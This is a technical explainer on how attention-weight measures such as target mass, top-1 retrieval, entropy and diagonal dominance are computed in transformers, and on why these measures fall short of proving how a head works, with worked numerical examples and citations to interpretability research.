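# Measuring retrieval and aggregation in transformers from attention weights, and what the measures prove

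## What an attention head computes and what a claim about its mechanism says

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Inside it, units called attention heads move information between positions in the text. When a head updates a position, it assigns that position and each earlier one an attention weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers can easily record and plot these weights, so they often infer what a head does from them. For example, if a model answers a question correctly while one head puts most of its weight on the words that contain the answer, they might conclude that the head retrieved the answer.

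People have argued about that inference for almost as long as transformers have existed. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the architecture for machine translation, remarked in passing that attention could make models easier to interpret, since many heads seemed to follow the structure and meaning of a sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes how researchers then visualised attention and went on to debate whether it is enough to explain a model's internal workings. Some of the disagreement arises because people use a sentence like "This head retrieves the answer" either to describe where attention weights are large or to claim how the model would behave on texts that nobody has tried.

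### From tokens to the output of one head

Given the prompt "Ana lives in Oslo. Ben lives in Lima. Cara lives in Rome. Ben lives in", a competent model continues with "Lima".

The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. A head that helps the model answer "Lima" has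 to push the vector at the final position, directly or through later layers, in a direction that raises the logit of "Lima".

Feed-forward layers and attention heads are the two kinds of component that add to the residual stream. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, so only attention heads can bring "Lima" to the end of the prompt. Each layer has several heads (eight in the original model), and each head adds its own output independently of the others in that layer.

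To update the final position, the last "in", an attention head multiplies the vector there by a learned matrix, W_Q, to produce a query. It multiplies the vector at every position j by two other learned matrices, W_K and W_V, to produce a key k_j and a value v_j. The query and keys determine how much each position's value contributes to the head's output. For each position, the head takes the dot product of the query and key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and divides it by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, which makes the gradients in the next step too small to train on.

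That next step is the softmax, which turns scores s_j into weights:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

Before the softmax, a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. Those positions get a weight of exactly 0, so the model cannot use the text it has to predict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the result for one query as a probability vector over the tokens that query can read from. Stacking these vectors, one row per query, gives a matrix with only zeros above its diagonal because of the mask.

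In an invented example, d_k is 4 and the query's dot products are 2 with the first token ("Ana"), 0 with "Oslo", 6 with "Lima" and 0 with "Rome". All other tokens score low enough to ignore. Dividing by √4 gives 1, 0, 3 and 0, whose exponentials are 2.72, 1, 20.09 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum, about 24.8, gives attention weights of 0.11, 0.04, 0.81 and 0.04.

The head then averages the values by these weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix, W_O, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream. Because matrix multiplication is linear, the head could equally well multiply first and average afterwards:

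head output = W_O Σ_j a_j v_j = Σ_j a_j W_O v_j

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses the form on the right, which is more useful for reasoning about mechanisms because it gives each position j a separate contribution, a_j W_O v_j. Suppose that, at an attention weight of 1, each city's W_O v_j adds 5 to the logit of that city's name, and the first token's adds nothing to any of them. Then, if no later layer interferes, the head adds 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 to the logit of "Lima" and 0.2 each to "Oslo" and "Rome". The 11% of attention on "Ana" adds nothing to any city's logit.

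For the query to match the key at "Lima", the vector at "Lima" must already contain something about Ben, because the word alone doesn't indicate who lives there. Some earlier head must have added that information. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of dependence composition, where the output of one head can feed the query, key or value of a later one. The weight of 0.81 therefore depends partly on components that a picture of this one head leaves out.

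### Where a head reads and what it writes

In the formula, W_Q and W_K determine the weights a_j, while W_V and W_O determine the vectors W_O v_j that the weights multiply. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit, which sets where the head reads, and the second pair the OV circuit, which sets what it writes.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* uses a thought experiment to justify analysing where a head attends separately from what information it moves. The model is run once to record every head's attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. In the second run the queries and keys have no effect, and in an attention-only model, ignoring normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

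The separation also limits what one head can do. Elhage and colleagues consider a head in a model with a single attention layer that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". Its OV circuit's output depends only on the attended token, "keep", so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" whether the current token is "in" or "at". The head must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

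Two heads can therefore have identical attention weights and write entirely different things. If only W_O changes and the weight on "Lima" stays at 0.81, the head might raise the logit of "Peru", lower that of "Lima", or write along a direction that no later component uses. Its attention weights would be the same in every case. Gema and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki", which is correct if the question was who lives near the tower.

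### Retrieval and aggregation

Completing "Ben lives in" is a case of retrieval, in which the model has to carry information from one earlier item to the position that needs it. If the prompt instead ends with "The number of people listed is", the task becomes aggregation. The model then has to combine information from many items, because no single record contains the answer "three".

The usual measures add up the attention weight on the right tokens, check where the peak falls or quantify the spread. They are based on the expectation that retrieval produces a sharp peak and aggregation an even spread. This is a reasonable first guess for retrieval, but aggregation is trickier because a head computes an average, which discards the total. Three records with identical values and a weight of 1/3 each produce exactly the same output as six such records at 1/6 each. To recover a count, the model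 needs something else to compare the records with. For instance, if the first token always scores the same as a record, its share of the attention is 1/4 with three records and 1/7 with six, and a later feed-forward layer could in principle convert that share into a number. A head that supports counting in this way and a head that merely blurs its input could both show flat attention.

The standard test of retrieval is needle-in-a-haystack, which Gema and colleagues credit to Kamradt (2023). The experimenter places a fact (the needle) inside a long text (the haystack), asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats this with the needle at different depths and with texts of different lengths (LOOM-Scope evaluation toolkit documentation). The test suits attention research because the experimenter knows which tokens hold the answer. In the literal version, the answer appears word for word in the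 needle. In harder versions, such as the Eiffel Tower question, the model has to infer the answer from the needle's meaning. A good score shows that the model as a whole found the fact, but not which heads were involved.

### Five claims that sound alike

Let X stand for the tokens that hold the needed information, here "Lima". A researcher who points to a head with a weight of 0.81 on X might be making any of these claims:

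1. The head attends to X.
2. The head carries information from X.
3. That information affects the answer.
4. The head is needed for the answer.
5. The head carries out a stated algorithm.

Attention weights directly show only that a head attends to X, but they also give some evidence for the rest of a claim about its mechanism. The weight is a factor in the head's computation, so a weight of 0 guarantees that the head copies nothing from that position, which is much more than a large weight guarantees. The head may still get the same information from another position if an earlier head has moved it there.

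A head carries information from X only if what it writes depends on what X holds. If replacing "Lima" with "Cairo" in the record leaves W_O v_j unchanged, the head was attending to the city without passing on which city it was. Even when the head does write the city, the answer may not depend on it, because later layers can leave it unused or cancel it.

The claim that a head affects the answer is in turn weaker than the claim that the model needs the head. Another head may bring the same city to the final position, so that the model answers "Lima" with or without the first one. A model may also need a head that takes nothing from X, for example because later layers rely on a constant signal that the head supplies. Showing that the model needs a head therefore does not establish the weaker claims, such as that the head takes information from X.

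The claim about an algorithm is the strongest because it covers prompts in general. "Find the record whose name matches the name in the question, and copy its city" and "Copy the city in the second record" are different rules, but they give the same output and attention weights on the prompt about Ana, Ben and Cara. If Ben's record were moved to the front, the two rules would copy different cities. A claim about an algorithm therefore implies predictions about other prompts, such as those with reordered records, a fourth person or two people called Ben.

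To learn more than where a head attends, researchers usually intervene in the model. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution and measure how the output changes. Zero ablation sets that contribution to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains that using the mean lowers the risk of giving later layers an input that never occurs in normal operation.

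Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves a component's output on the Louvre prompt, inserts it during the Colosseum run, and measures the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would locate the components that track language, but might miss the ones that process the landmark.

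Removing the fuse from a working kettle is like an ablation, and the kettle stops. Moving a good fuse from a working kettle into a dead one is like a patch, and if the dead kettle now boils, the fuse was all it lacked. Neither test would show that fuses heat water. Heimersheim and Nanda make the corresponding distinction for models. Patching a state from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Interventions also have weaknesses, since other components can compensate for a missing head.

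Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the gap between evidence and claim using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations in observed data, the next covers the effects of interventions, and the top covers what would have happened on the same input under a change that nobody made. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the rung above. On their account, an ablation that changes a model's behaviour supports a claim about that particular ablation on the prompts tested, but does not yet show that the component is the only place where the behaviour arises. The rival rules for Ben's record are a good argument for this strict standard. Removing the head would ruin the answer "Lima" under either rule, so the ablation could not distinguish between them.

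## How the four measures are calculated

To compare heads, researchers summarise each head's attention weights in one or two numbers. The usual measures are target attention mass, top-1 correct retrieval, normalised entropy and diagonal dominance. They can give very different results for the same head, and each depends on choices that papers often describe only in an appendix.

Suppose a prompt lists four records (Ana lives in Oslo, Ben in Lima, Cara in Rome, Dan in Cairo) and then asks where each person lives, in the same order. One head has these weights from the four questions to the four cities, and none on any other token:

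| Query | Oslo | Lima | Rome | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cara | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Dan | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Key i is correct for query i, so the weights on the correct keys lie on the diagonal. Every question comes after all the records, so the causal mask hides none of the cities. The head puts the most weight on the correct city for Ana, Ben and Cara, but for Dan it puts more weight on Oslo than on Cairo, the correct city.

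### Target attention mass

Let T_i be the set of tokens that hold what query i needs. Target attention mass is the sum of the weights on those tokens:

m_i = Σ_{j ∈ T_i} a_ij

The measure ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers usually report its mean over queries. A head that spread its attention evenly over n keys would score |T_i| / n, which is 1/4 here. The four rows above score 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, so the mean is 0.60, or 2.4 times this chance level.

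The measure suits synthetic tasks, where the designer knows the target. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) applies it to associative recall, in which a model reads a list of token pairs and must later produce the partner of a given token. In the first layer, the second token of each pair should attend to the token just before it. For three recall models that differ in random seed, the mean mass on that token was 0.51, 0.59 and 1.00. The target is the token needed for one intermediate step, not the answer, so the number depends on the researcher's hypothesis about how the model solves the task.

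For aggregation, T_i contains every relevant item, and the sum does not measure how evenly the head covers them. If three records are relevant, weights of 1/3 each and weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 both give a target mass of 1.

### Top-1 correct retrieval

Top-1 correct retrieval is the share of queries whose largest weight falls on a correct key. With Q queries:

top-1 = (1/Q) Σ_i 1[argmax_j a_ij ∈ T_i]

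The bracket is 1 when the peak is on a target and 0 otherwise. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and if each query had one target, a randomly placed peak would be right 1/n of the time. The head above scores 3/4 because Dan's row peaks on Oslo. The 0.3 on Cairo doesn't raise the score, and neither does the wide margin of the peak in Ana's row.

Top-1 depends only on the order of the weights, so multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change it. Suppose every query and key vector grows by a factor of √2, which doubles every score before the softmax. Within each row, the new weights are proportional to the squares of the old ones. Ana's row changes from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to about (0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), and mean target mass rises from 0.60 to 0.78, while top-1 stays at 3/4. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (2026), a paper on retrieval among similar distractors, chooses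 the softmax temperature, which divides all the scores, to raise the mass on relevant items. It notes that this is not the same as minimising top-1 error.

Top-1 is easy to confuse with the "top1 prob" reported in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), a paper about a training algorithm. "Top1 prob" is the mean of each row's largest weight, wherever it falls. For the matrix above, that is (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.625, and it would still be 0.625 if every peak were on the wrong city. The same paper counts how many scores in a row lie within 0.001 of the maximum, and treats a count near 1 as healthy. This check is also useful for top-1, because many implementations of argmax return the earliest position when values tie. A head with perfectly flat attention would then score 100% on a test that always puts the answer first.

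### Normalised attention entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a row is:

H_i = −Σ_j a_ij ln a_ij

A weight of 0 contributes 0 to the entropy. H_i is 0 when one key receives all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n keys receive equal weight. Dividing H_i by ln n gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1.

For Ana's row, the weight of 0.7 contributes 0.25 and each weight of 0.1 contributes 0.23, for a raw entropy of 0.94. Dividing by ln 4, or 1.386, gives 0.68. Ben's and Cara's rows contain the same numbers in a different order and also score 0.68, while Dan's scores 0.92. The mean is about 0.74. Exponentiating the raw entropy gives an effective number of keys, which is easier to picture. Ana's row is as spread out as an even split over 2.6 cities, and Dan's is as spread out as an even split over 3.6.

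The worked head, which finds three cities out of four, has a normalised entropy of 0.74. This is slightly below 0.78, the expected value if every possible set of four weights is equally likely. Uniform attention scores 1 by definition, but it is a poor baseline for chance because randomly chosen weights are rarely uniform. For 1,000 keys, the expected value rises to 0.94, so normalising puts prompts of different lengths on the same scale but doesn't give them the same baseline.

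Researchers use entropy when they have no marked target, or when they want to compare many heads quickly. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Each head had 4 blocks of features to attend to in one dataset and 35 in the other. The maximum raw entropy is about 2.6 times higher with 35 blocks than with 4, so the paper normalises entropy before comparing the two datasets. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) keeps entropy raw, which is harmless because it compares models at the same context length, either 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) computes attention entropy on selected puzzles and classes the results as exploratory,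 not as an explanation of how the models work.

### Three meanings of diagonal dominance

The simplest usage compares the mean weight on the diagonal with the mean weight off it. In the worked matrix, the diagonal averages 0.60. The other twelve entries add up to 1.6 and average 0.13, so a correct city gets 4.5 times as much weight as an incorrect one on average. Uniform attention gives a ratio of 1, and the ratio has no upper limit. When the targets lie on the diagonal, the ratio adds no evidence beyond target mass, because it can be calculated from the target mass and the number of keys, n. Each row sums to 1, so if the mean diagonal weight is d, the off-diagonal mean must be (1 − d) / (n − 1).

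*Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) computes a closely related measure, the diagonal's share of a matrix's total absolute weight. On an attention matrix with one target per row, this would again equal target mass. The paper instead applies it to a matrix of learned parameters, after rescaling each column, to track how structure emerges during training, so a value near 1 describes the model's parameters, not where any head attended in a particular text.

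In linear algebra, a matrix is strictly diagonally dominant if the absolute value of every diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The weights in a softmax row are non-negative and sum to 1, so the condition becomes a_ii > 1 − a_ii, or a_ii > 0.5. The result is a single yes or no for the whole matrix. Three rows of the worked matrix pass, but Dan's fails, so the matrix isn't strictly diagonally dominant. Attention spread evenly over two or more keys always fails. Mathematicians care about the condition because it guarantees that the matrix has an inverse. It is a strict test of retrieval, because a diagonal weight above 0.5 guarantees that the row peaks at the correct key, but a row can also peak there with a weight far below 0.5.

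Speech researchers mean something else again, because they care how far attention strays from the diagonal. Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, first give each row a centrality:

C_i = 1 − Σ_j a_ij |i − j| / max_j |i − j|

The sum is the average distance from position i to the positions it attends to, and the denominator is the largest distance available in that row. The diagonality D is the mean of the centralities C_i over all rows and runs from 0 to 1. In the first row of a 5 × 5 matrix, full weight on position 1 gives a centrality of 1, full weight on position 5 gives 0, and an even spread gives 0.5.

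Ana's row in the worked matrix has an average distance of 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 out of a possible 3, so its centrality is 0.80. Ben's and Cara's rows also get 0.80, and Dan's gets 0.47 because its largest weight is three columns from the target. D is 0.72. If Dan's row had 0.4 on Rome and 0.2 on Oslo instead, D would rise to 0.75, but target mass, top-1 and entropy would stay the same. Giving credit for weight near the target makes sense for speech, where neighbouring slices of sound overlap in content. It doesn't make sense for a list of records, where Rome and Oslo are equally wrong as Dan's city.

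Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to the 12-layer encoder of a speech recogniser trained on read-aloud newspaper text. Average diagonality rose unevenly from 0.575 in the bottom layer to 0.925 in the top one. Attention spread evenly over a long sequence gives about 0.56, so the bottom layer had almost no diagonal. They concluded that the top layers weren't using the attention mechanism, and trained new models to check. With a feed-forward layer in place of the top attention layer, the character error rate on one test set was 3.4%, against 3.5% for the original design. Replacing two layers gave 3.6%, and replacing six gave 4.2%. The training results were therefore consistent with the attention measure for the top two layers. Diagonality was also high in layers 7 and 8, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that those might be replaceable too, but they didn't test this.

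In that experiment, i indexes positions, so a strong diagonal means that each position attends to itself and the head moves nothing between positions. In the worked matrix, i indexes matched questions and records, so the same number supports a nearly opposite conclusion, that the head reads the right record. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) formalizes the self-attending case. It treats a diagonal and an attention sink (a token that receives much of the attention weight) as alternative ways to switch off a head's attention, and proves a condition under which the sink is less demanding.

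A diagonal can also be there because somebody trained it in. *Many-to-Many Voice Transformer Network* (2020), which converts one speaker's voice into another's, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with distance from the diagonal. Since the two recordings can differ in length, it measures positions as fractions of each recording. The penalty multiplies each weight by

1 − exp(−(n/N_s − m/N_t)² / 2ν²)

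where n and m are the positions, N_s and N_t are the two lengths and ν sets the width of the band that escapes the penalty. With ν = 0.1, a weight that is off by a tenth of the recording costs 0.39 times its size, and one that is off by three tenths costs 0.99 times its size. After such training, a diagonal attention matrix shows that the penalty worked.

### A shifted matrix and a crowded one

If we shift every row of the worked matrix one column to the right and move its last weight to the front, Ana's question puts 0.7 on Lima, Ben's on Rome and Cara's on Cairo. Dan's row becomes (0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2). Entropy doesn't change, because each row still contains the same four weights. Target mass falls to 0.125, half the chance level, and top-1 falls to 0. Diagonality drops to 0.50, the value for uniform attention over four positions.

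In the opposite case, a single query has 1,000 keys, with 0.02 of the attention on the target and the rest spread evenly, so each of the other 999 keys gets just under 0.001. The target gets about 20 times as much weight as any other key, so top-1 is perfect. Yet 98% of the attention is elsewhere, and normalised entropy is 0.99, close to the value of 1 for a head with no preference. Depending on the measure, someone could fairly describe this head as a flawless retriever, a weak one or a uniform averager.

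| Measure | Worked matrix | Shifted by one | Scores doubled | One query, 1,000 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean target mass | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Top-1 correct | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Mean normalised entropy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Diagonal ÷ off-diagonal | 4.5 | 0.43 | 10.7 | 20 |
| Rows with target above 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Distance-weighted diagonality | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.51 to 0.59, by position of the target |

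In trained models, heads with equally concentrated attention can also differ in usefulness. In the first layer of the model that Gupta and colleagues studied, two heads had the same normalised entropy of 0.22 on a dataset that required computing a × b + c. Ablating one of them shifted the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head in any layer, while ablating the other had almost no effect.

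The evidence from Tokui and colleagues supports the same conclusion but is weaker. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters that divided the same attention budget into heads of different widths. Models with heads of width 256 and 512 had similar average entropy while producing answers, but scored 35.5 and 41.2 out of 100 on a set of long-text tasks. The gap in scores is uncertain because each design had only three training runs, with standard deviations of roughly 4 and 6 points.

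### Choices that change the result

**Target span.** The researcher has to decide which tokens count as the target. Suppose a query can see 40 tokens and puts 0.30 of its attention on "Lima" and another 0.10 on the rest of "Ben lives in Lima". The target mass is 0.30 if the researcher marks only the city and 0.40 if they mark the whole sentence. But the chance level rises from 1/40 to 4/40, so the head is at 12 times chance with the narrow span and 4 times chance with the wide one. If the head's information is stored one token later than the researcher expects, for instance on the full stop, a narrow span can miss it completely, much as in the shifted matrix.

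When many tokens count as targets, it also matters whether a paper reports the total weight or the average per token. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) reports both for a task in which the query should attend to tokens with a matching tag. The total depends on how many tokens have the matching tag. If half of them do, a head that ignores tags puts half its attention on the targets.

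**Context length.** In Ana's row, Oslo gets seven times the weight of each rival, which corresponds to a lead of ln 7, or 1.95, in the scores that enter the softmax. If the number of cities rises to 1,000 and that lead stays the same, Oslo's weight falls from 0.70 to 7 / (7 + 999), or about 0.007. Relative to chance, however, its weight rises from 2.8 times to 7 times. *Sessa* (2026), which proposes a new attention-based architecture, proves that one of n keys gets at least 1 − δ of the weight if its score leads the next-highest by at least ln((n − 1)/δ). With 4 keys, a lead of 2.3 guarantees a weight of at least 0.7, but with 1,000 keys the same guarantee requires a lead of 8.1. A drop in target mass on longer texts can therefore come from the extra keys alone, without any change in how well the query matches its target.

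**Visible keys.** Under a causal mask, the query at position t can attend to only t keys, so each row has its own chance level, 1/t, and maximum entropy, ln t. A query that spreads its attention evenly over 4 visible keys in a 16-token text has a normalised entropy of 1 if the researcher divides by ln 4, and 0.5 if they divide by ln 16. The first query can attend only to itself, so its maximum entropy is 0. Its normalised entropy is therefore undefined, and the researcher has to exclude that row.

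The mask has an even larger effect on diagonal measures when i indexes positions. In a four-token text, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the tokens the mask allows has rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The diagonal averages 0.52, the other entries average 0.16, and diagonality is 0.69. These figures are close to the worked matrix's 0.60, 0.13 and 0.72, even though this head doesn't distinguish between tokens. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem because their speech encoder had no causal mask.

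Many heads put much of their weight on a sink token, such as the first one, for reasons that have little to do with the text. Suppose Ana's question puts 0.60 on the first token, 0.28 on Oslo and 0.04 on each of the other cities. If the researcher counts the first token, target mass is 0.28 and the peak falls on the wrong token. If the researcher drops it and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, the row becomes (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), target mass rises to 0.70 and the peak falls on Oslo, the right token. Normalised entropy changes only from 0.65 to 0.68.

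Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, rescaled attention weights in this way for image models. They wanted to measure how far across the image a head's attention reaches, so it was reasonable to remove a special classification token that has no place in the image. But rescaling hides how much attention the remaining tokens originally received, so a head with 99% of its weight on the sink can look like a precise retriever. Reporting the sink's share next to the rescaled figures avoids this.

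**Order of averaging.** Averaging rows before computing entropy gives a different result from averaging their entropies. If one row puts all its attention on Oslo and another puts all of it on Lima, each has an entropy of 0, but their average is split evenly between the two and has a normalised entropy of 0.5 over four keys. Averaging all four rows of the worked matrix gives (0.325, 0.25, 0.275, 0.15), which has a normalised entropy of 0.97, while the average of the four rows' normalised entropies is 0.74. Gupta and colleagues point out that the error always runs in this direction. Entropy is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of an average is never lower than the average entropy. They therefore computed entropy separately for each query and sample. Averaging first makes selective heads that choose different keys on different prompts look like aggregators.

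Target mass doesn't have this problem, because averaging the heads' weights first gives the same result as averaging their target masses, but top-1 does. For example, if the correct answer is Lima, in the second position, two heads with weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5) both peak in the wrong place, but their average, (0.25, 0.4, 0.1, 0.25), peaks on Lima.

**Pooling over heads.** On the tag-matching task in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, two of the four heads put nearly all their attention on tokens with the matching tag, one did the reverse, and one had almost no preference. The average over all four shows a mild preference for matching tags, which describes none of the heads well.

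Reporting only the best head creates the opposite problem, because a head can score well by chance. With four queries and four keys, a head whose peaks fall at random has a 1 in 256 chance of getting every query right. In a model with 1,000 such heads, about four would have a perfect top-1 score. The simplest safeguard is to choose the head using one set of prompts and report its score on another.

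### When normalising entropy reverses a conclusion

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) is a real case where the formula determined the finding. Li, Wu and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a language model writes out its reasoning and gets a reward if the final answer is right. They wanted to know which tokens of the reasoning were most useful for training, so they ranked the tokens within each response by attention entropy. For each token, they averaged the attention weights over all heads in one middle layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, then computed the entropy of the average. They called the bottom 20% of tokens anchors and the top 20% explorers.

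Whether anchors, the tokens with concentrated attention, attend to nearby text depends on whether entropy is normalised. Under raw entropy, anchors appeared to attend to nearby text, while explorers attended much further back. Under normalised entropy, anchors had a slightly longer average attention distance than explorers and put less of their weight on nearby tokens.

This is because later tokens can see more text. For example, an early token might see 100 positions and spread its attention evenly over 80 of them, while a late token sees 8,000 and spreads its attention evenly over 200. The late token is more diffuse by raw entropy (5.3 against 4.4), but the early token is more diffuse by normalised entropy (0.95 against 0.59). Only the late token can attend thousands of positions back, so the group with more late tokens will tend to look less local, and the choice of formula determines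 which group that is.

Li and colleagues checked this by repeating the raw-entropy analysis on only the first 512 tokens of each response, where visible context varies less. The difference in distance shrank substantially, and it was also weak when they kept only the 256 largest weights for each token and rescaled them. Under all four definitions, however, anchors needed fewer positions than explorers to accumulate a given share of their attention. They concluded that entropy measures how concentrated attention is and is only weakly related to how far it reaches. That is surely right, but the agreement across definitions is weak confirmation, because entropy and the number of positions needed both measure the same spread.

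Raw entropy suits questions about how many positions a head draws on, and normalised entropy suits questions about how selective it is given what it could have read. A token that attends evenly to 16 positions has the same raw entropy whether it can see 100 positions or 8,000, but its normalised entropy is 0.60 in the first case and 0.31 in the second. Neither depends on how far away those positions are, so questions about distance are better answered by measuring it directly. Santiago Toledo and Martínez measured both entropy and distance, because a head can concentrate on a single token that is either adjacent or at the far end of the image.

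Li and colleagues averaged over heads before computing entropy, so their explorers may also include tokens whose heads each focus sharply, but on different positions. They describe explorers in their appendix as combining several intermediate results, and sharp heads could do that as well as diffuse ones.

All the measures in the table below use only the weights a_ij, so none of them registers what a head writes.

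| Measure | Range | Even attention, one target among n visible keys | What it registers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target attention mass | 0 to 1 | 1/n | Share of attention on the marked tokens | How the rest is distributed; relevant tokens that nobody marked |
| Top-1 correct retrieval | 0 to 1 | No unique peak; 1/n if ties break at random | Whether the largest weight falls on a correct key | The size of the weight and the margin over rivals |
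| Normalised entropy | 0 to 1 | 1 | How selective attention is, given the visible keys | Which keys get the weight, and how far away they are |
| Diagonal ÷ off-diagonal mean | 0 upwards, no limit | 1 | How strongly key i outweighs the average other key | Anything beyond target mass and n; correct keys off the diagonal |
| Strict diagonal dominance | Yes or no | No, for n of 2 or more | Whether every query gives its own key more than half | Clear preferences that stay below 0.5 |
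| Distance-weighted diagonality | 0 to 1 | About 0.5 to 0.56 without a causal mask | How close attention stays to position i | Whether closeness matters for the task |

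## What the mathematics of attention leaves undetermined

The four measures leave out what a head writes, so one set of attention weights is compatible with many computations. Many different sets of weights are also compatible with the same computation. Small examples are enough to show both points without a trained model.

### Large weights on small writes

Position j contributes a_j W_O v_j to the head's output, so a position with a large attention weight a_j can still contribute little if W_O v_j is small. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on "Lima", the correct city, and 0.1 on "Rome". At full attention, the "Lima" position would add 0.1 to the logit for "Lima", and the "Rome" position would add 5 to the logit for "Rome". The head then adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to "Lima" and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to "Rome". Target mass is 0.9 and attention peaks on the correct city, but the head raises the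 wrong city's logit more.

The softmax limits the weights but not the values. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) compares attention to an older model of memory in which each stored pattern has an address and a separate pointer to its content. Keys act as addresses and values as pointers. The derivation compares queries with keys, so it requires both to have a standard length, but the values can have any length.

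A small weight still limits what a position can add. If no write is longer than 5, a position with a weight of 0.001 contributes at most 0.005, while a position with a weight of 0.9 might contribute anything from 0 to 4.5. Writes vary in length in real models. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reports that taking vector length into account reduces the apparent attention to special tokens in BERT, a 2018 language model that reads text in both directions.

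### Different weights with the same output

Suppose a head reads three tokens whose writes are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The head outputs 2 if it puts all its attention on the middle token. It also outputs (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 if it puts half its attention on each of the outer tokens. The first pattern looks like retrieval of the middle item, and the second looks like aggregation of the other two.

| Weights | Output | Weight on the middle token | Normalised entropy |
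|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 2 | 0 | 0.63 |

Any weights of the form (t, 1 − 2t, t), with t between 0 and 1/2, give an output of 2. Target mass and normalised entropy can therefore each take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the output, and later layers receive only the output.

Different attention weights can produce the same output when there are more weights than equations. Suppose there are three tokens and each value is a single number. The weights must sum to 1, and the weighted average of the values must equal the output, which gives two equations for three unknowns. In a real head, each value is a vector of d_v numbers, and each of those numbers adds one equation, so n tokens give n unknowns and at most d_v + 1 equations.

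Brunner, Liu and colleagues derived the general result in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), where they call attention weights identifiable if the head's output uniquely determines them. Unconstrained weights would stop being identifiable once the sequence length n exceeded d_v. Attention weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, so n has to exceed d_v by more than one token. The weights can then change in at least n − d_v − 1 independent directions without affecting the output. BERT's heads have a d_v of 64, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 such directions. A head with a d_v of 128 that reads 32,000 tokens has at least 31,871. Under a causal mask, n counts only the visible tokens, so the weights of early queries may still be identifiable.

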